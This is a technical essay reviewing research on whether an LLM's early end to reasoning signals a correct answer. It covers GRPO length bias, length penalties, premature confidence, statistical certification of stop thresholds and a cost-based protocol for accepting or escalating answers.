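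Comparing low-effort runs that finished with high-effort runs that were cut off doesn't show that a low-effort stop is a better sign of a correct answer. When both runs were still going at 512 tokens, the difference in accuracy was small and neither setting was clearly better. High-effort runs could also be more accurate when the researchers let them finish.

A better test for our purposes compares low and high effort on questions where both runs stopped early. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b had 357 pairs of runs that both finished within 512 tokens. Its low-effort answers were 6.8 points less accurate (95% interval 3.5 to 10.5). For gpt-oss-120b, the two settings were about equally accurate on 500 such pairs. So an early stop was less reliable at low effort for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

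Low effort also makes early stops so common that they barely help single out the answers more likely to be right. At that setting, gpt-oss-20b finished 93.8% of its MMLU-Pro runs within 512 tokens and got 64.2% of all its answers right, so the PPV of an early stop must lie between 62% and 68%. At high effort, only about 24% of runs finished that soon, so a token threshold chosen at one setting can be useless at another.

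Carlon and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave each answer option. Among wrong answers from finished low- and medium-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and setting. Among wrong answers from the interrupted high-effort runs, the share was 0.3% to 25%.

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, penalises such errors heavily. A probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a loss of 9.2. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b at low effort was 23.6 points more accurate than the interrupted high-effort runs, yet its average log loss was much worse (8.9 compared with 3.4). Finishing its reasoning had made the model nearly certain of its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. For many of these errors, the probability of the chosen answer would probably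 have given a user no more warning than the stop did.

### How training can tie length to correctness

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Devic and colleagues tested, has the model write a group of answers to each question. In the simplest case, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each answer's advantage, $A_i$, is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring some safeguards that limit the size of each update, training then makes every token in the answer more or less probable in proportion to

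$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose the model writes four answers to the pens problem, two right and two wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Answer | Length | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | +1 | +0.020 |
| Right | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Wrong | 50 | −1 | −0.020 |
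| Wrong | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one. Among right answers, it favours the short one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the weaker penalty encourages longer wrong answers, which people can mistake for a sign that the model is learning to reason.

This should raise the PPV of an early stop, because fewer wrong answers would finish within the budget. But the grader marks an answer only after it is finished, so the model can only learn to write more in situations that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as a hard-looking question or a contradiction halfway through. The signal could therefore work on questions like those in training and fail on others.

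The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to an update. It predicts a larger effect in GSPO, a related method, with right answers coming to dominate the updates and responses getting shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. However, harder questions could produce the same pattern, and in Devic and colleagues' tests the signal was just as strong without the division by length.

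### Training a model to stop sooner

Developers often add a length penalty to the reward to shorten reasoning traces. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a version in which a right answer gets a reward of $1 - \gamma|y|$ and a wrong answer gets zero, whatever its length. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a right answer of 50 tokens gets 0.95 and one of 200 tokens gets 0.80. The penalty applies directly only to right answers, but the model may learn to be brief in general, which would shorten wrong answers too.

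The paper also shows that this reward gives the model too little credit for solving hard questions. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, and wrong answers contribute no length penalty to that average. If only one answer in four is right and it takes 2,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares its length with 500 tokens and so gives it less credit.

Whether PPV rises or falls depends on which answers get shorter. Take 1,000 invented runs, of which 800 are right, and keep the token budget and overall accuracy the same:

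| | Right answers that finish early | Wrong answers that finish early | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 40 | 90.9% |
| Wrong answers get longer | 400 | 20 | 95.2% |
| Only right answers get shorter | 600 | 40 | 93.8% |
| All answers get shorter | 720 | 160 | 81.8% |

If all the answers get shorter, PPV drops close to the base rate of 80%, even though the model is as accurate as before.

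*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports evidence that fits this last case. During training with two kinds of length penalty, the correlation between length and correctness started out negative, meaning that longer answers were more often wrong, and gradually moved towards zero. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster and also lowered training accuracy faster. A correlation can weaken simply because lengths vary less, so a better test would compare PPV at the same token budget before and after training, but published comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

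Shorter traces needn't make a model less accurate. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses truncation during training as its length penalty. It cut output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods, and it attributes those methods' accuracy losses to poor optimisation rather than to the length penalty. But after such training, nearly every run might finish within the old threshold for an early stop, so an operator would have to choose a new threshold after each round of training.

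In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose when to stop reasoning. They forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace and inserted a special stop token where that answer matched the one at the end of the trace. The model first learned to write this token itself, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for stopping early and answering correctly. When the model is used, a separate classifier must approve each stop it proposes.

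Across four benchmarks, average trace length fell from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, so the stop can't be a reliable sign of correctness in most runs. This is partly because ESTAR's classifier is trained to predict whether stopping would preserve the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. The classifier also uses token probabilities, so an ESTAR stop is partly based on logits.

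### Settling on an answer too soon

A model can also have its answer before it has done any reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, maths, search queries and choices between software tools. The answer changed in only 32% of cases. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after its answer last changed.

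For most of these questions, then, the model's final answer was the one it would have given with no reasoning. We can't tell from the length of its trace when it settled on that answer. The length may mostly reflect how much the model writes to explain or check an answer, which would also account for how little harm the concise instruction did.

Settling early is harmless if the answer is right and the reasoning supports it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, examined the reasoning. They cut each trace at 11 evenly spaced points, sampled answers at each, and recorded how many matched the final answer. If agreement didn't rise clearly along the trace (a rank correlation below 0.4), they called the model's confidence premature. Another model, o3-mini, then looked for logical flaws:

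| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature confidence | Flaws per trace, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA and small on GPQA and MuSR. It isn't just a matter of wrong answers having bad reasoning. Among right answers on CSQA, 12.5% of the traces with premature confidence contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. (This comparison used a cutoff of 0.5.)

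I'm not sure how far to trust the flaw counts, because one of the paper's examples looks mistaken. In it, the model must say which ideas a man called James might not like. It rejects one option in its reasoning because James would probably favour it, and picks another. Gai and colleagues present this as an answer that contradicts the reasoning, but from their description the two seem consistent.

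Flawed reasoning and wrong answers also don't always occur together. On MuSR, 67.2% of right answers had at least one flaw in their reasoning, and 18.7% of wrong answers had none. Premature confidence doesn't imply an early stop either, since a model can settle on an answer immediately and then write thousands of tokens. The results are a reason not to treat an early stop as evidence of sound reasoning, but they don't measure the positive predictive value of an early stop.

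In one training experiment, Gai and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At some points in training, the model stopped writing any reasoning and gave only the final equation. When the researchers told it to write out its reasoning, it got 59% of 100 problems right, compared with 98% for a version that had kept reasoning normally. If a model skips its reasoning on every problem, an early stop can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

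*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that in 33.8% of errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. This doesn't show that early settling predicts mistakes, because the figure covers only wrong answers, and the model may settle early on right answers just as often.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which an open-weight model was asked about a trip to a car wash and recommended walking without working out how the car would get there. As with the solver whose head start favoured the wrong answer, stopping early did not mean the answer was right.

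Truncation also nearly led to a wrong conclusion in the study. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to reduce wrong commitments to between 45% and 95% of runs, depending on the condition, but 31 of the 35 runs with no commitment had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rates were between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

### Giving up

Stopping early can also make sense for a model that has no good answer. Wang, whose comparison of humans and models came up earlier, describes a standard rule for deciding whether to keep thinking. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value of the best answer available after $t$ steps and $\kappa$ the cost of another step. It is worth continuing if

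$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\bigr] > \kappa$$

The left side is small when the answer is already good, because there is little to gain, and also when the answer is poor and the next step is unlikely to improve it. Both cases lead to an early stop, so an observer who sees only the stop can't tell which one occurred.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, 2025) reports behavior that looks like giving up. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles got harder, then shorter again on the hardest ones, although the models had tokens left. These shorter traces accompanied failure, since accuracy had collapsed on the hardest puzzles.

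Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that listing every move for a large Tower of Hanoi could exceed a model's output limit. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves. A model might stop early because the full answer wouldn't fit, even if it could produce the right method. These are good objections to conclusions about whether models can reason. They give less support to treating an early stop as a sign of confidence, since a model that stops for lack of space still hasn't given a full correct answer.

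In Wang's comparison of attempts at the same visual puzzle, by contrast, models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones, while people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones. Some people seem to give up quickly, but others fail after a lot of work. Among wrong human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid and the slowest quarter had 79.

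On a relational reasoning task, however, the models' successful traces were about 36% longer than their unsuccessful ones when Wang analysed the models separately from the humans. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the estimate is uncertain. The data also contain just one attempt per model and question, so the comparisons are between different models on the same question and can't show whether a given model writes more when it is about to fail.

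Both patterns could be real if models persist on problems somewhat beyond their ability and stop early on problems far beyond it. Then an early stop would work well as a signal of confidence on a benchmark of moderate difficulty but mislead users on the hardest questions.

Carlon and colleagues report a possible example in a note on trace lengths. On the olympiad-level maths problems of Omni-MATH-2, Qwen3-8B closed its reasoning immediately, leaving an empty trace, in 980 of 4,011 responses. Qwen3-14B did so in 223 of 4,039. A score based on trace length would rank these among the most confident answers. The models may have done their working in the answer instead, so an empty trace doesn't prove that they gave up. A useful next step would be to compare the accuracy of these responses with that of the rest.

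## What it takes to certify a stop signal for use

Answers after an early stop were right 99% of the time for one model on GSM8K and about 64% of the time for another. Anyone who wants to accept answers because the model stopped early therefore needs accuracy figures for their own model and questions.

### What to measure

An early stop has to be defined before the data are collected. The definition includes the model version, prompt, decoding method, effort setting and token budget, and whether that budget covers the trace alone or the answer too. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K with room for 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Practically every trace closed, after 153 tokens on average, because the model did its working in the answer instead. If only trace tokens counted, nearly every run would be an early stop, and the PPV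 would be close to the base rate of 79.0%.

The test questions should be new, drawn from the intended use, and have known answers. Public benchmark questions may have been in the model's training data, and they rarely have the same mix of difficulty as real traffic.

PPV needs to be reported with the base rate and the share of answers accepted. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, gave Qwen3-8B a total of 4,096 tokens for each of 500 competition maths problems. The model finished with a right answer on 7.6% of them and a wrong one on 0.4%, so a natural stop had a PPV of 95% but accepted only 8% of the questions. That is 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones, too few to tell a PPV of 85% from one of 98%.

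An overall PPV can also hide a group of questions on which the signal fails. If 90% of early stops come from easy questions and are 98% correct, and the rest come from hard questions and are 70% correct, the overall PPV is 95.2%. So the results should be split by difficulty and answer format, and measured again for each new model version. At 512 tokens, Nie and colleagues found natural stops in 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's runs on GSM8K but only 0.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's, so the same rule would have accepted almost no answers after an upgrade to the larger model.

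### How many stops are enough

Nie and colleagues support their lower accuracy figure, 96.3% of 475 stops, with a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, the true PPV is at least

$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}} = 0.963 - \sqrt{\frac{3.00}{950}} = 0.907$$

The bound is valid but loose. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25. Answers that are right 96.3% of the time have a variance of only 0.036. The Wilson interval uses the variance that goes with the accuracy:

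$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the PPV ($z = 1.96$) runs from 94.2% to 97.7%. The paper's Hoeffding bound is one-sided, and the comparable Wilson bound is 94.6%. The data therefore support a higher PPV than the paper's bound suggests, but not quite one of at least 95%.

The same formula gives an interval of 97.6% to 99.6% for the 99.0% figure. The two intervals barely overlap, although both describe early stops by the same model on the same benchmark at the same budget. Differences in the runs or the grading therefore matter about as much as sampling error, and the intervals don't account for them.

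The smallest sample that can support a given PPV is one without errors. If the true PPV were only 95%, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row would be $0.95^n$. This drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so 59 stops without an error support a PPV of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For a PPV of 99%, the same calculation gives 299. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Stops needed for a PPV of at least 95% | Stops needed for a PPV of at least 99% |
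|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Hoeffding's inequality would require 600 error-free stops for 95% and almost 15,000 for 99%.

Planning for exactly 59 stops is risky because a signal with a true PPV of 99% has a 45% chance of at least one error in 59 stops, and a single error means failing the test for a PPV of 95%. With 153 stops and up to three errors allowed, the same signal passes 93% of the time.

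A user has to label more questions than the required number of stops, because not every run stops early. If 37.4% of runs stop early, getting 59 stops takes about 158 questions and getting 299 takes about 800. If 0.7% stop early, getting 59 takes more than 8,000 questions. A separate guarantee for each group requires 59 stops from each group. Eight runs on one question don't count as eight stops, because their errors tend to occur together.

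### Choosing the threshold on the same data

All these figures hold only if the user fixed the rule before looking at the answers. Suppose the user instead tries 20 unrelated rules, each with a true PPV of exactly 95%, and each rule accepts 59 answers. Each rule has a 4.8% chance of making no errors. The chance that at least one of the 20 makes no errors is 63%, and the user would choose such a rule.

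The inflation would be smaller for a series of token budgets, though it wouldn't disappear, because the budgets overlap. Every run that finishes within 400 tokens also finishes within 500. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it once on another. If the same questions must be used for both, the user can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the rules. With 20 rules, each then needs 117 error-free stops instead of 59.

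### Risk control step by step

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of testing to set thresholds. Its software pauses the reasoning after each paragraph, forces a trial answer separate from the reasoning, and computes a signal such as the answer's average log-probability. It can then end the run in two ways.

If the signal rises above an upper threshold, the system accepts the current answer. A wrong answer accepted this way is a false positive, and the false positive risk is the share of all questions on which this happens.

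If the signal falls below a lower threshold, the system gives up and passes the question on, for instance to an expert. This threshold rises as the run uses more tokens, so a signal that isn't increasing eventually falls below it. The loss from giving up is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If ten steps were left and the trial answer would have been right at eight of them, the loss is 0.8. The average loss over all questions is the false negative risk.

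The user chooses a limit for the risk and labels a validation set. For every signal and threshold, the software replays the recorded runs, computes the risk and adds a safety margin, the same Hoeffding term as before. It then keeps the setting that wastes the fewest tokens among those whose total does not exceed the limit.

With 50 validation questions and a risk limit of 20%, the margin at 95% confidence is 17.3 points. An upper threshold that accepts two wrong answers has a measured risk of 4%. Adding the margin gives an adjusted risk of 21.3%, so the threshold fails. A stricter threshold that accepts one wrong answer has an adjusted risk of 19.3% and passes.

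With only 50 questions, the margin alone is 17.3%, so no threshold could meet a lower limit, even with no errors. An exact binomial calculation would reduce that minimum to 5.8%. Wang and colleagues randomly split a set of AIME problems 40 times, using 50 for validation each time. The risk on the test problems stayed below the limit when they used the margin, but often exceeded it when they didn't.

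The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results because its margin covers one threshold fixed in advance, while the procedure searches many. Wang and colleagues give a correction, which would widen the margin to 27.6 points with 100 candidate thresholds, but they didn't apply it in their experiments. They also note that the guarantee holds only partly when both thresholds are used, because giving up on some questions changes the error rate among the rest.

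A limit on false positives isn't a limit on errors among accepted answers, either. If a rule accepts 60% of answers, and 20% of all answers are wrong but accepted, a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Chen and Li's system averages the negative log-probability of the least expected 10% of an answer's tokens and rejects the answer if this score is too high. On the 500 maths problems, with a target of 6.5%, it submitted wrong answers to 7.1% of all problems. (Their guarantee concerns the average over many calibrations, so a single result can exceed the target.) Since it submitted answers to 41.0% of the problems, 17.3% of the submitted answers were wrong. A user who cares about PPV should run the binomial test on the accepted answers alone.

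### A learned rule against a fixed budget

Dong and colleagues control another risk, the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and an early exit gets wrong. They call these questions lost. In one of their examples, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its trial answers along the way were 99, 99, 112 and 119, then 109 from token 512 onwards. A rule that stops at 256 tokens returns 112, so the question is lost.

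They compared two kinds of stopping rule. A static budget cuts every trace at the same length and forces an answer. The learned rule is a logistic regression that predicts, at up to 14 points in a trace, whether stopping there would lose a correct answer. Its eight features describe the tokens used so far, the log-probability and entropy of the trial answer, whether that answer has been stable, and how often words such as "wait" appear.

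Certifying a rule involves counting its losses on calibration questions and applying an exact binomial test. For each kind of rule, testing runs from the most cautious setting to the most aggressive and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, so the 5% error level doesn't have to be divided among dozens of thresholds. It does have to be divided between the two kinds of rule if the user wants to choose whichever uses less compute after testing. This raises the minimum number of calibration questions needed to certify a rule with no losses from 59 to 72.

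With at most 5% of questions lost, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than the static budget for the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less, although in one of those settings the order changed when the researchers sampled new traces. Replacing the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality had a larger effect, cutting the learned rule's average saving over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark from 22.7% to 0.9%.

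The study also shows that combining length with token probabilities can help a lot or do harm, depending on the questions. On the Qwen3 maths problems, removing the confidence features cut the learned rule's saving by 9.7 points, and removing the token count cut it by 5.6. The best single group of features saved less than the static budget on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, removing the confidence features raised the saving for all four models.

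Certification is little help in deciding whether to believe an answer. A question that full reasoning gets wrong can't count as lost, so a certified rule may return any number of wrong answers to such questions. Qwen3-8B with the certified learned rule got 73.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so more than a quarter of its answers were wrong even though the rule met its 5% limit.

### When the questions or the model change

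Each of these guarantees assumes that the labelled questions and the later ones come from the same source, and that the model, prompt and sampling settings stay the same. To test what happens when the source changes, Dong and colleagues certified rules on one benchmark and used them on another with the same model. With the static budget, the share of lost questions exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs and reached 50.8%. With the learned rule, it exceeded 5% in 18 pairs and reached 45.0%.

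Whether the static budget broke the limit depended mostly on the direction of the move. It did so in 17 of the 22 pairs where the new benchmark had longer traces, and it lost 22.6% of the questions when moved from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. In the other 22 pairs it broke the limit once, but saved far fewer tokens than it could have. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average loss under 5% in all 44 pairs. Numerical confidence scores also degrade after transfer. In Althoubi's study, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.343.

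Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they calibrated on maths and tested on science questions. The false positive risk stayed below the limit, perhaps because the wide margin left room for the change. But when they calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, the margin was too small to absorb the excess risk for one upper-threshold signal, the token count. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on length, although their rule forces an exit after a set number of tokens instead of waiting for a natural stop.

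*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need labelled questions. It uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets after each paragraph that the signal will be above its recent trend. The system accepts the current answer when the gambler's money reaches 20 units. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

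This bound needs no calibration and holds however often the software checks. It limits the chance of stopping when the signal wasn't really rising, but without labelled questions, it has no link to whether the answer is correct. If a model makes a mistake in the pens problem and its confidence in the answer 59 rises steadily, the signal really is rising, so the software can stop and return the wrong answer without violating the guarantee.

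An operator has to keep labelling a sample after deployment. Checking a random sample of accepted answers is enough to estimate the PPV of an early stop. To estimate losses as Dong and colleagues define them, the operator must also let the model finish its reasoning on the sampled questions, because the comparison requires the answer it would have given without the early exit.

### The test of 3,520 answer-agreement rules

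In the example about Allen's age, the first two trial answers were both 99, so a rule that stops when two answers agree would have returned this wrong answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether any version of this rule is safe. They recorded complete traces from two models on three maths benchmarks with three random seeds, 18 combinations in all. They then replayed the traces under 3,520 rules that differed in how many recent trial answers had to agree, how often the software prompted for one, and how early they could stop the reasoning.

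The researchers fixed three gates before the evaluation. The most cautious allowed an average accuracy loss of 1 percentage point and required a token saving of at least 10%. The others allowed a loss of 2 points for a 20% saving and 3.5 points for a 30% saving. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations. The researchers call the test preregistered, but they recorded and hashed the plan in their own repository and didn't deposit it with an outside registry.

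No rule passed any gate on the development questions. Only 40 rules kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. On the training questions, 478 rules had passed the cautious gate. A study that both chose and tested its rule on the training questions could have reported success.

DEER, which forces an exit when the trial answer is confident enough, passed all three gates. At its most cautious setting, it saved 28.2% and lost 0.33 points. It also passed on held-out questions and on two models not used in the selection. When the researchers computed the confidence score at the points where the agreement rules had made their checks, the best saving within 1 point of loss rose from 0.2% to 13.9%. This suggests that a logit-based score carried information beyond whether the answer was stable.

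Mo and colleagues say the failure happens because the model has to give a trial answer even when it hasn't reached a conclusion. On one MATH-500 problem, the model gave 37 as its trial answer ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, by the end of its trace. Rewording the request changed the trial answer 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time near the end.

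The result depends somewhat on the gates. Each combination counts equally, and some contain only six AIME problems, so one extra error there lowers average accuracy by 0.93 points, when the permitted loss is 1 point. With every problem weighted equally, 634 rules stayed within 1 point, and the best of them saved 9.1%, short of the required 10%. Agreement was also the best signal in the tests by Lee and colleagues, who compared accuracy at a given token use and set no limit on accuracy loss, but using it to accept answers early lowered accuracy by about 9 points at a 30% saving.

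DEER's passing result doesn't automatically transfer to other settings, either. Nguyen and colleagues found that DEER lowered accuracy on maths and science by 3 to 12 points, and another version of it lost 4.8 points with one of the two models that Mo and colleagues tested. All of these rules force the model to stop, so the test isn't direct evidence about natural stops, but it does show that a settled answer doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is finished.

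### A protocol for accepting or escalating answers

Suppose that a company wants to accept some answers automatically and send the others to a person. The stop is worth using if it leads to cheaper decisions than the alternatives, and that depends on the cost of both kinds of error. Let a needless review of a right answer cost 1 unit and an accepted wrong answer cost $\lambda$ units. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $\lambda(1-p)$ and escalating it has an expected cost of $p$. Accepting is cheaper when

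$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Chen and Li derive the same break-even point for a model in training that loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. When $\lambda = 20$, the break-even point is 95.2%.

In the non-thinking runs on GSM8K with a cap of 256 tokens, 1,106 right answers and 65 wrong ones stopped early, and 48 right answers didn't. With $\lambda = 20$, accepting the early stops gives a loss of $65 \times 20 + 48 = 1{,}348$ units. Sending all 1,319 answers to a person gives a loss of 1,154, one unit for each right answer. The early stop's PPV of 94.4% is below the break-even point, so using it is worse than sending every answer to a person. With $\lambda = 5$, using the stop gives a loss of 373 units, compared with 825 for accepting every answer and 1,154 for sending every answer to a person.

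A fair comparison of the stop with its rivals could run as follows:

1. Fix the model version, prompt, decoding method, grading rule and $\lambda$. Check a sample of the grader's "right" marks as well as its "wrong" ones.
2. Collect labelled questions from the intended use and divide them at random into development, certification and test sets. Keep variants of the same question together.
3. Run the model once per question with an ample budget that isn't in the prompt. Record the trace length, the total length and the token probabilities. Because the cap is hidden, these runs also show which answers would have stopped early at any smaller budget.
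4. On the development set, choose the cheapest threshold for each of four rules: an early stop at the budget that the company would actually use, full trace length, a logit-based score such as the average log-probability of the answer, and a combination of length and score.
5. On the certification set, run the binomial test on the answers that each rule accepts. With four rules sharing a 5% error level, each needs at least 86 accepted answers without an error to support a PPV of 95%.
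6. On the test set, compare the total cost of the rules that passed with the cost of accepting everything and of escalating everything. Report PPV, base rate and share accepted for each, split by difficulty and answer format.

For the combination, a logistic regression is enough:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log L + \beta_2 S + \beta_3\, S \log L$$

Here $L$ is the trace length and $S$ is the logit-based score. The last term lets the same score count for less after a long trace, as the trial answers in Peng and colleagues' tests suggest it should. The regression should predict whether the answer is right. Dong and colleagues instead use a label for whether stopping would make the model miss a question that it would get right with full reasoning. That label suits a decision about saving tokens, but it treats a wrong answer as safe whenever full reasoning would also be wrong.

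Full trace length can beat an early stop only by using a different threshold, and observing it takes more tokens. In the GSM8K runs by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 460 tokens with a cap of 512 and 744 with a cap of 2,048. If the best length threshold is close to the cap, the company can save the extra tokens by cutting off unfinished runs there and escalating those questions.

All four rules are applied to the same answers, so the difference in cost between any two depends only on the questions where they disagree. The company can estimate an interval for that difference by resampling the test questions with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing the difference each time. If the interval for the difference between the combined rule and the logit-based score alone includes zero, the test hasn't shown that length adds anything, and the company can use the score alone. If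 its provider withholds token probabilities, the relevant comparison is between the early stop and escalating everything.
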